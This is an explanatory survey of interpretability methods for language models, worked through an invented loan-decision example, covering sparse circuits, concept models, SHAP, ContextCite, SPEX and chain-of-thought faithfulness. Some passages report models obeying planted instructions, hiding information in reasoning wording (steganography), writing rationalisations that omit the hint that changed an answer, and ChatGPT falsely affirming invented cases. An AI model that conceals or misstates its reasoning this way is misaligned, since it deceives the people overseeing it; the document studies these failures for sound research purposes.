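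The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step copies that distinction to the end of the string.

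The researchers used their understanding of another circuit to predict a mistake. The model determines how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This result is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible description would be, because the prediction could have failed.

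Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think the method is unlikely ever to produce a model that competes with the best. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each circuit by hand, and in most of their experiments the model could process only 256 tokens, less than half the loan file.

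*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This brings them closer to decomposability, though that standard requires an explanation of every part.

### Language models that work through concepts

A concept-bottleneck model calculates its answer from concepts that people can name. A strict version of the loan model would first estimate "late payments" and "steady employment", then choose between "approve" and "decline" using only those estimates. *Steerling-8B* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, applies a looser form of this idea to a language model with eight billion parameters.

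The company first had software label the training text with about 33,000 concepts. Steerling-8B processes its input through many layers and then rebuilds the result as a sum of three parts: k for the labelled concepts, u for about 100,000 further concepts that the model found during training, and ε for whatever remains. The last step, W, is linear, so the scores for the next token split exactly:

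W(k + u + ε) = Wk + Wu + Wε

In the loan example, the score for "decline" might be the sum of 2.1 from "late payments", −0.4 from "steady employment" and 0.3 from the remainder. Users can also suppress a concept and see whether the answer changes. Guide Labs reports that the concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to each token. That figure includes concepts the model learned on its own, which people still have to interpret.

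The exact sum covers only the last part of the calculation. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) sets out the model's steps, in which ordinary attention and other network layers come before the concepts. A loan officer could therefore see that "late payments" raised the score for "decline", but not how the model found late payments in the file. Working through the model by hand would still take about 500 years per token.

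A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training concepts to match human labels could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The linear last step partly answers this, because each concept's contribution is part of the score. But the label may still be misleading. If the value for "late payments" also rose with certain postcodes, the bank would see exactly how much that value contributed to the score, but the label wouldn't show that it partly reflected postcode.

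According to the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In Guide Labs' summary of the report, Steerling-8B averages 51.6 over seven benchmarks, while the six comparison models range from 48.2 to 67.3. These figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the interpretable design and how much to less training. Smaller models that the company trained with and without the concept step provide a better test. Those with it predicted text slightly worse, and the gap stayed constant as computation increased about a thousandfold.

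If independent researchers confirm that result, Steerling-8B would have a much smaller disadvantage than OpenAI's sparse models, though it is also less transparent. Guide Labs itself calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model". It is also a base model, so the bank would still have to adapt it to follow instructions.

### Letting the language model read and a scorecard decide

The bank could instead use an LLM only to extract facts from the file, and make the decision with a scorecard. In this invented example, the bank declines any application with four points or more:

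| Fact | Scoring rule | Value the LLM extracts | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past three years | 3 points for two or more | 2 | 3 |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | 2 points above 40% | 35% | 0 |
| Time in current job | 1 point if under a year | 8 months | 1 |
| Savings worth three months' spending | Minus 1 point if yes | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **Decline at 4 or more** | | **4** |

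Every step after the extraction is simulatable. The applicant can add up the points and see that with one missed payment instead of two, the total would be 1 and the bank would approve the loan. No separate explanation is necessary, because the total is calculated directly from the table.

The LLM's extraction remains opaque. If the applicant missed one payment, and it appears in both a bank statement and a reminder letter, the LLM might count it twice. The scorecard would then give a faithful explanation of a mistaken refusal. The applicant could correct the mistake with bank statements, without understanding the LLM. But the bank must show the applicant every extracted value, including the "No" for savings, because the applicant can't correct an omission without seeing it.

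The choice of facts in the scorecard matters too. If it awarded points for "unreliable character", the LLM could base its answer on the applicant's postcode, and someone reading the scorecard would see the points but not how the LLM had judged the applicant's character.

A short scorecard also limits the damage from extraction errors, a point Rudin makes about clerks who type data into COMPAS. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. With four entries, about 4% will.

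The bank loses some information by using the scorecard. The file may contain a letter explaining that the applicant missed both payments while in hospital, and the scorecard has no place for it. But the loan officer can see that and consider the letter separately. By contrast, Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

Leonelli's "Glassbox" framework is a more elaborate version of this arrangement, with a Bayesian network in place of the scorecard. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities attached. Experts and legal authorities would specify the network in advance. An LLM would propose values for the variables, and the network would check whether they fit together. In Leonelli's example of eligibility for benefits, the LLM extracts "unemployed" with high confidence but also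 finds weak signs of regular income. The software then prompts it to recheck the income evidence, and the network calculates a probability of 0.87 that the applicant is eligible.

The network would treat the LLM's output as uncertain evidence. Suppose that 10% of applicants have missed two payments, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that the LLM's output is nine times as likely to list two missed payments for an applicant who has missed them as for one who has not. When the output lists them, multiplying the odds by nine gives 1 to 1, so the probability that the applicant missed two payments is still only 50%. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody yet has a sound way to derive such ratios from an LLM's token probabilities.

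Leonelli proposes the framework but does not claim to have built it, and the benefits applicant is hypothetical, so no results show that it makes better or more contestable decisions than an LLM alone. Leonelli's comparison with post hoc methods lists the framework as stable across similar inputs, but this holds only if the LLM extracts similar values from similar files. The second look at the evidence could also bias the reading of an unusual but truthful file towards what the network predicts. Another LLM turns the network's result into prose and could misstate the reasons, so a fixed template would be safer.

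Leonelli acknowledges that the most serious weakness is that an LLM may systematically miss the wording that signals an important fact. Even a correctly designed network will then reach wrong conclusions. Nothing in the network's structure would reveal the problem, so the bank would have to compare a sample of the extracted values with the original files.

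## Scoring the parts of a prompt

Feature attribution scores each part of a model's input by its influence on the output. The parts can be words, sentences or whole documents. For example, a bank that uses a language model to assess loan files can find out which parts of a file changed the output.

Suppose an invented file contains only two facts that could count against the applicant. A is a missed payment and B is a short time in the current job. The bank runs the model on four versions of the file and records v, the probability of "decline":

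| Facts left in the file | v |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.9 |

### LIME's local stand-in

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The user makes many copies of an input with different parts removed, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple model that predicts the outputs from a list of the parts still present. Atakishiyev and colleagues write the objective for a language model f as choosing the simple model g that minimises

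L(f, g; Nₓ) + λ × Ω(g)

Here L measures how much g's outputs differ from f's on inputs in Nₓ, the neighbourhood of the file x. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how heavily that complexity is penalised. In LIME, g is normally a weighted sum with few terms, and the weights are the scores.

If all four versions of the small file count equally, the best-fitting sum is 0.15 + 0.5A + 0.2B, where A (the missed payment) and B (the short job tenure) are 1 if the fact is present and 0 if not. The two facts therefore score 0.5 and 0.2. But LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. With weights of 1 for the complete file, 0.5 for each copy missing one fact and 0.25 for the copy missing both, the scores become 0.53 and 0.23. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) note in *ContextCite* that LIME's users choose this weighting by rule of thumb, so the scores depend partly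 on that choice.

The sum is also slightly off for the original file, predicting 0.85 where the model gave 0.9. *Towards Transparent AI* lists this as a weakness of LIME. It also lists that a part's score need not rise when the model relies more on that part, and that an absent part can still receive a score.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time, and note how much the total rises when a particular member joins. That member's share is the average rise over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee applied the idea to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP, with parts of the input as the members. *Genshin* (2024), which uses SHAP to score tokens for sentiment and spam classifiers, gives the formula. For part i in a set N of n parts, it is

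φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of the other parts. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two facts can be added in only two orders. If the missed payment comes first, it raises v from 0.2 to 0.6, a rise of 0.4. If it comes second, it raises v from 0.3 to 0.9, a rise of 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average of the two rises, 0.5. The short job tenure adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two Shapley values add up to 0.7, which is exactly the difference in v between the complete file and the file with neither fact.

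These numbers depend on what "removing" a fact means. Suppose the bank removed the missed payment by deleting its line, which left an apparently clean record. It could instead have replaced the line with "payment history unavailable", which might also count against the applicant. Say v then rises to 0.5 with neither fact and to 0.8 with the short job tenure alone. The other two values stay the same because those versions still contain the missed payment. The missed payment now adds 0.1 in either order and the short job tenure adds 0.3, so their ranking has reversed, even though the model and its answer to the actual file have not changed.

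Both rankings are valid, but one compares the applicant with somebody who has a clean record, and the other with somebody whose record is unknown. An applicant who asks "would I have got the loan if I hadn't missed that payment?" needs the comparison with a clean record. *Towards Transparent AI* lists the lack of a clear rule for choosing a baseline among SHAP's limitations. A bank that reports a score without its baseline doesn't tell the applicant whom they were compared with.

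Computing Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of parts. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, runs LIME on a sample of subsets with a particular weighting. A subset that keeps k of n parts has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. With 12 parts, a subset that keeps or removes just one of them counts about 250 times as much as a subset of six. For the complete and the empty input the formula divides by zero, which amounts to infinite weight. The fit must then match the model exactly at both ends, and this makes the scores add up.

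### Gradients and relevance propagation

If the bank has the model's parameters, it can score a file without rerunning the model on altered copies. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, and software can calculate how fast the output would change if each number changed slightly. These rates are called gradients, and one backward pass through the network produces them for every token. Researchers then combine each token's gradients into one score, for instance by adding up their sizes.

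A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose a credit model adds 0.3 to an applicant's risk for each missed payment up to two, and nothing after that. For an applicant with four missed payments, the gradient is zero, although missed payments added 0.6 to the risk. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan addressed this in 2017 with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input and multiply that average by the difference between the two. With a baseline of zero missed payments, the average gradient is 0.15, and multiplying it by four gives the full 0.6. The user again has to pick the baseline, which is harder for text than for a count of payments.

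Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's output score and divides it among the units of the last layer, then among those of the layer before, and so on back to the input, keeping the total constant. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) notes that the method was first used on pixels in image classifiers, and adapts it to the transformer, but only to measure the importance of attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention step within a layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers applied the method's rules inside the attention blocks but did not redistribute relevance through the other main component of each layer.

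Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, an attention-aware version of LRP, in 2024. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a close variant to forecasting models, calculating each score as the input multiplied by a gradient with modified rules. This takes a single backward pass however many tokens the input has, which is useful for long prompts, but the scores may not match the effect of removing the text. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines that mismatch. A bank that used the method to shortlist passages should still delete the top few and rerun the model.

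### The dispute over attention

The network already calculates attention weights, but using them as scores requires someone to choose how to combine them. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads in each layer produces 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens. The weights also don't show what later layers do with the information that attention passes on.

Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that people should not read these weights as reasons. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with gradient scores, and they could substitute very different weights with almost no effect on the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping the weights for one input doesn't show that a trained model could have worked that way. They also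 pointed out that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. Both papers mainly studied recurrent networks, an older design that uses far less attention than an LLM, so neither settles the question for the bank's model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues have more relevant evidence. They averaged the attention weights over all heads and layers and checked whether deleting the highest-scoring sentences made the model's response less likely. These averages did nearly as well as their own method on Llama-3-8B but quite poorly on Phi-3-mini, another small language model, so they are not safe to use on a new model without a check. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that includes this check by learning from the effects of deletions how much to rely on each head's weights. This supports a middle position in the dispute, that attention weights contain information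 about influence but researchers need another kind of test to extract it.

### From two facts to 600 tokens

A file of 600 tokens has about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ subsets, so computing exact Shapley values token by token is infeasible. If the bank divides the file into 12 passages, there are only 4,096 subsets, and it could try them all in 68 minutes at one second per run. This loses detail, since a passage that mentions both a salary and a missed payment gets only one score.

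An LLM returns text instead of a number, so someone must choose what to score. The bank could use the probability of the word "decline", or the probability that the model would write exactly the same paragraph. It could also have the model write a new reply to each altered file and measure how similar that reply is to the original. These choices can give quite different results. Deleting the applicant's name makes a paragraph that begins "Ms Ortega's application" much less likely, so her name would get a high score on the second measure even if it had no effect on the refusal.

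A bank can also score a single sentence of the reply, with the text before it held fixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate a problem with this method using the reply "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so scoring the second may identify no source, even though the birth year came from the documents. The problem is worse for the loan model because it gives its reasons after the word "decline". A score for "The applicant's income is too low" would show what led to that sentence, not to the refusal.

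Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Suppose a file contains the passage "The applicant has repaid every loan. Her brother lives with her. He missed two payments last year." Without the middle sentence, a reader may well take "he" to be the applicant. Some methods insert a placeholder instead, but such placeholders were rare in the training data of most generative models. Either way, the bank learns how the model responds to damaged files that no customer would submit.

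Finally, randomness can hide small effects. If the bank samples 20 answers for a file with a true refusal rate of 0.8 and counts the refusals, its estimate of the rate has a standard error of about 0.09. The bank could easily miss a passage that shifts the rate by 0.1. It can avoid this noise by reading the probability of "decline" directly, if the model's provider makes such probabilities available.

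### ContextCite and TokenSHAP

In 2024 several groups tried to make attribution affordable for prompts. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT, scores sentences. It works as follows:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sentences.
2. Make random versions of the prompt in which each sentence has an even chance of staying.
3. For each version, calculate the probability p that the model would write its original response, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
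4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts these values from the sentences present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

The researchers found that 32 altered prompts were enough, even though one example had 98 sentences. This works because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of influential sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. They also found that their weighting identified more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP's did, particularly with few runs.

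ContextCite also did well at finding planted instructions. The team hid instructions in articles to make the model do something else, such as refuse a request, and the method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples. In one apparent miss, an article about a town in New York mentioned a protester who had set himself on fire, and ContextCite gave that sentence the top score instead of the planted text. The model refused to summarise the article even without the planted text, so the score was probably right.

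The method is less reliable when several sentences contain the same information. For example, a bank statement and a reminder letter might both mention the missed payment, and either document might be enough to raise the probability of "decline" from 0.2 to 0.9. Deleting only one would leave the probability at 0.9, so a simple deletion test would score both at zero. Shapley values would give each 0.35. A weighted sum would also split the credit, but it would wrongly predict that deleting one document makes the refusal less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few altered prompts to test the fitted sum before trusting it, which would catch such errors with little extra computation.

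The other main complaint was the compute required, because even 32 runs make an explanation take 32 times as much compute as the answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute needed to score sources by deleting them one at a time, for instance by using a smaller model in place of the large one, and reports that this makes the explanations faster to produce but less faithful.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) needs no access to probabilities. It has the model write a new reply to each shortened prompt and compares the words of that reply with those of the original. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent. To test this, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether those words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated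 the words, and 0.017 when scores were assigned at random. TokenSHAP did best, but the gap for random scores suggests that the test is noisy.

The way the method compares replies is a bigger concern for a bank. "We can approve this loan" and "We cannot approve this loan" share nearly all their words, so a measure based on shared words would treat the most important change as a minor one. Horovicz and Goldshmidt also report that scores vary between runs. In their tests, random combinations came closer to the exact Shapley values than simple one-token deletions did only when the sample included at least about 40% of all combinations. That would mean about 1,600 runs for 12 passages, and far too many to be practical for 600 tokens.

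### Facts that matter together

All these methods give each part its own score, which hides how parts combine. In the small loan file, the missed payment alone adds 0.4 and the short job tenure alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.2 divide this extra amount evenly between them. An applicant might want to know that the model treats the combination as especially serious.

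Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the film review phrase "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words treat "never" and "fails" as positive, although each is normally negative and only the pair is praise. SPEX looks for such combinations with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the model's outputs as a sum of one term for every subset of the input. With f(S) for the output when the parts in S remain, the term for a subset T is

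F(T) = (1 / 2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × f(S)

For the pair of facts in the loan file, this gives (0.2 − 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.05, the amount by which the equally weighted sum 0.15 + 0.5A + 0.2B differs from each of the four values. Long prompts have far too many subsets to check, but Kang and colleagues found that nearly all the terms are close to zero. They choose which parts to hide with an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications for recovering a message from a noisy signal. They can then work out from the outputs which few terms are large.

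One example is a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX showed that both occurrences combined with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the error, which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar problem instead of the modified one.

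SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. The researchers noticed that when a combination of several parts matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so the researchers train a set of trees to predict the LLM's outputs and then read the combinations from the trees. In their tests, the number of runs for n parts was between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n). By that formula, 30 sentences would require roughly 300 to 1,200 runs, and 600 tokens roughly 11,000 to 44,000.

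The table gives the scale at which researchers tested each method. For SPEX and ProxySPEX, faithfulness measures how well the fitted explanation predicts the model's output when random parts of the input are hidden.

| Method | Size of input tested | Runs of the model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | Datasets averaging 32 to 166 sentences | 32 to 256 | Matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and one-at-a-time deletion |
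| TokenSHAP (Horovicz and Goldshmidt) | Prompts of unreported length | At least one per token | Separated original words from random ones better than two baselines |
| SPEX (Kang and colleagues) | Up to about 1,000 parts | About 20,000 for 100 parts | Up to 20% better than single-part scores |
| ProxySPEX (Butler and colleagues) | 60 to 512 parts | About a tenth of SPEX's | About 15% to 25% better than single-part scores |

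Butler and colleagues computed their single-part scores with the same kind of regression that ContextCite uses, and the regression's accuracy stopped improving as they added runs. They cite earlier results in which SHAP did even worse, predicting the outputs less accurately than guessing the average every time.

If each of 600 tokens has an even chance of staying, almost every altered file in these tests keeps between 250 and 350 of them. This matters to the bank because an explanation can score well by predicting how the model handles files missing about half their tokens, and still be poor at predicting what happens when one sentence of a complete file changes. The SPEX and ProxySPEX faithfulness tests also used models with at most eight billion parameters.

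More faithful explanations are not necessarily easier to understand. In two of the tests, ProxySPEX needed around 200 terms to keep its accuracy, more than an applicant would read. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX found the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering questions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues in response that the annotators had marked a flat list of items, whereas SPEX produces logical combinations. The agreement therefore doesn't show that people can understand the combinations, and the paper concludes that researchers still find them difficult to interpret.

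### Proofs, disagreements and sanity checks

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that some scores can be no better than random guessing for predicting how a model behaves, and better sampling won't fix this. The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear if the scores for two models added together equal the sum of each model's scores. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The models must also be flexible enough to take many shapes, as neural networks are.

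Suppose, for example, that a model's only input is income. An income of 40,000 gives a probability of 0.8 for "decline", and the average probability over all incomes is 0.5, so the SHAP score for income is 0.3. Raising the income to 41,000 might lower the probability to 0.7 in one such model and increase it to 0.9 in another. Both models can have the same average and therefore the same score, so the applicant cannot tell from the score whether earning more would help.

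The theorems apply only to methods that meet all their conditions, and even for those methods they don't show that the scores always mislead. They also don't undermine a report that deleting a passage lowered the probability of "decline", because that is an observation rather than an inference from a score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model repeatedly. To find out whether 1,000 more in income would help, the bank should add 1,000 to the income and rerun the file.

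In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six common methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. The results often differed on which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the model's output. The data scientists they studied had no principled way to resolve such conflicts and tended to choose by personal preference. Some disagreement is legitimate because the methods answer different questions, as the two rankings of the missed payment showed. But a lender that chooses a method after seeing the results can pick whichever is least embarrassing, so it should fix its method and baseline in advance. The builder of a model can also manipulate such scores to hide a factor that the model uses.

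Lipton warns that a tiny change to the input may produce a very different saliency map, and the same warning applies to these scores. Leonelli considers such instability unavoidable whenever a simple model approximates a complex one, and concludes that a person who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing the approximation rather than the decision. This is a strong objection to sending applicants a list of fitted scores, but it doesn't apply when the bank deletes part of the prompt, reruns the model itself, and reports the result.

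Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that an explanation of what a model has learned should, at a minimum, change when that learning is erased. They tested this by replacing an image classifier's trained parameters with random ones. Plain gradients passed, but some popular methods produced nearly the same picture as before, apparently because they were mostly tracing the edges of objects in the image. Retraining models on randomly shuffled labels gave similar results. A text method could fail in the same way by always highlighting rare words or numbers, which would look sensible in a loan file whatever the model had done. Passing the test doesn't show that a method is accurate, since its scores can depend on a model's parameters and still misrepresent the model's behaviour.

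### Using a score in the loan decision

Scores are most useful for finding the passage that mattered. If the model refuses a loan and one letter has by far the highest score, the loan officer can read that letter and see whether the model misunderstood it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish these scores from ordinary citations, which point to text that supports a statement. If a model misreads one missed payment as three, a citation might find nothing because nothing in the file supports the claim, but an influence score can lead to the misread line. Developers can also use scores to find an outdated policy document or a planted instruction, and auditors can use them to show that the stated reasons left out a passage that changed the result.

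A low score is harder to interpret. The passage may be irrelevant, or the model may have had the same information from another document or from its training. Tracing information to its source in the training data is a separate task that these methods don't perform.

These scores also can't show that an answer is right. Leonelli notes that they identify what influenced a prediction without showing whether it fits what experts know or respects the rules that apply to the decision. A missed payment and a postcode could both score 0.5, although one is a normal reason to refuse a loan and the other may be a sign of discrimination. The scores also can't establish whether listing them would satisfy the EU's AI Act, which is a legal question. If the letter explaining that the applicant was in hospital scores close to zero, and deleting it makes no difference, the model probably ignored it, but the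 loan officer still has to decide whether it should have counted.

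## Explanations written by the model itself

A bank that finds influence scores too costly or too hard to read can ask the model for its reasons instead. The model can write them at two different points. A requested reason comes after the answer, like the paragraph that follows "decline". A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. Let x be the loan file, y the answer, e the requested reason and c the chain of thought. The software then draws the texts in this order:

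- Requested reason: y from P(y | x), then e from P(e | x, y)
- Chain of thought: c from P(c | x), then y from P(y | x, c)

A chain of thought c can influence the decision because the model computes its answer from the file and c together, whereas the requested reason comes too late to do so. But the formula does not specify how much c matters. If the probability of "decline" is 0.8 whatever c contains, the chain of thought has no effect on the decision.

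Some systems produce both internal reasoning and a written explanation, so the explanation an applicant reads may differ from the reasoning that preceded the decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that the internal reasoning may be the more faithful of the two.

### Sarkar's case against self-explanation

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of its own output is not an explanation in the sense XAI researchers normally use. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts a new text one token at a time. An explanation of the mechanism would draw on the parameters, internal activity or training data that produced the original output. Sarkar holds that the model has no access to any of these when it writes the new text, so the text can't reflect them. The same argument applies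 when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt.

In "Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves", Advait Sarkar calls a model's explanations of its own output "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain. He does count LIME and SHAP as explanations, since their scores come from the model's actual behaviour.

Sarkar's main example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and that he could find it in legal databases. Sarkar would still allow these texts, but he proposes that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first state that it can't, and then give arguments for and against its answer. A loan officer could check such arguments against the file, and would find them useful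 even if they had nothing to do with how the model reached "decline".

When the model writes its reasons in the same conversation, it still has access to some information about how it reached its decision, so the argument that self-explanation is impossible goes too far. Attention lets each new token draw on the keys and values that the network computed for the loan file and used to arrive at "decline". Experiments would have to show whether training has taught the model to report this information accurately.

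### Three ways for reasoning text to mislead

A chain of thought has a better claim to be an explanation than a rationale written afterwards, because it comes before the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can still be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test. The loan cases are invented.

| What goes wrong | In the loan example | How to test for it |
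|---|---|---|
| Post hoc rationalisation: the prompt has already settled the answer, and the text justifies it | The postcode settles the matter, and the text builds a case from the applicant's income | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| Scaffolding: the model needs the extra tokens for its calculation, but the words don't describe that calculation | The text discusses savings while the network uses the extra tokens to weigh up debts | Remove or corrupt parts of the text, and check whether the answer changes as it should |
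| Steganography: the exact wording carries hidden information | "Customer" stands for low risk and "applicant" for high risk | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and check whether the model does worse |

Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports results for a comprehensive set of such tests.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, conclude from earlier studies that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. It isn't sufficient because the text often diverges from the hidden computation that produced the answer, and it isn't necessary because people can understand a system in other ways, such as by adding up a scorecard themselves. Barez and colleagues were responding to a common practice, as 244 of the 1,000 chain-of-thought papers they examined treated the text as a way to interpret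 the model. They want researchers to verify the text by other means, including checks against the network's internal activity.

### The hint test

Most of the evidence for unfaithfulness comes from one experiment, which Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Choose one of the other options at random, and add a hint in its favour to the prompt, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks it is correct.
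3. Ask again, and keep the question only if the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Researchers usually have a second language model judge this, because a search for keywords would also count texts that mention the hint only in passing.
5. Divide the number of texts that mention the hint by the number of answers that switched.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions with and without a hint, and 40 answers switch to the one the hint suggests. If 12 of those 40 explanations mention the hint, the score is 12/40, or 30%. The researcher knows that the other 28 explanations left out something that changed the answer. The remaining 60 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

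With only 40 cases, the score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The judge also makes mistakes: it agreed with human readers 80% of the time in Zaman and Srivastava's study. A judge that misread one text in five at random would count about 15 mentions here instead of 12. If the software samples its answers, some of the 40 might have changed even without a hint.

A bank could run the same test on files that its model approves. It would add a line such as "The branch manager expects a refusal" to each file, select the files where the decision changes to "decline", and count how many of the model's explanations mention the manager.

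### What the hint tests found

Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They also used BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. According to Veldanda's *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models in that experiment often gave a stereotyped answer and justified it without mentioning the feature that had influenced them.

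In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers used hints to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They too found that the models' written reasoning often omitted the hint. They still considered chains of thought valuable for spotting unwanted behaviour, as long as nobody relies on them alone.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the experiment with three small open models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. In every combination, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. When the researchers put the hint in the prompt's metadata or marked the suggested option with black squares, almost none of the explanations mentioned it.

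### Silence about a hint

Zaman and Srivastava reproduced these results to dispute the conclusions people draw from them. They argue that a network computes in many places at once, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. A text that doesn't mention the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. They offer three kinds of evidence.

Researchers replaced each chain of thought that had failed the hint test with three dots. The model's answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so a good number of the "unfaithful" chains of thought had contributed to the answer.

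They also had each model answer the same question many times, and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. If c of n texts mention it, that chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. For the professor's opinion, one model reached about 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For the metadata and the black squares, extra attempts hardly helped.

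This is weaker evidence than it appears. If every text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentions it would still be about 0.9. The measure can usefully separate a model that sometimes mentions a hint from one that almost never does, but an applicant gets only one letter, so the chance that a single text mentions the hint matters more to them.

Finally, they found that a hint can influence the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. In the bank's case, the manager's note might lead the model to emphasize the applicant's short time in the job, and that emphasis might then lead to "decline", which would make the chain of thought a cause of the refusal even though it omits the note.

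Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't prove an explanation false or irrelevant. But the omission is still a serious defect in a letter to someone who was refused a loan. The applicant would dispute what the letter said about the job and never learn that the manager's note had tipped the decision.

### Tests of newer models

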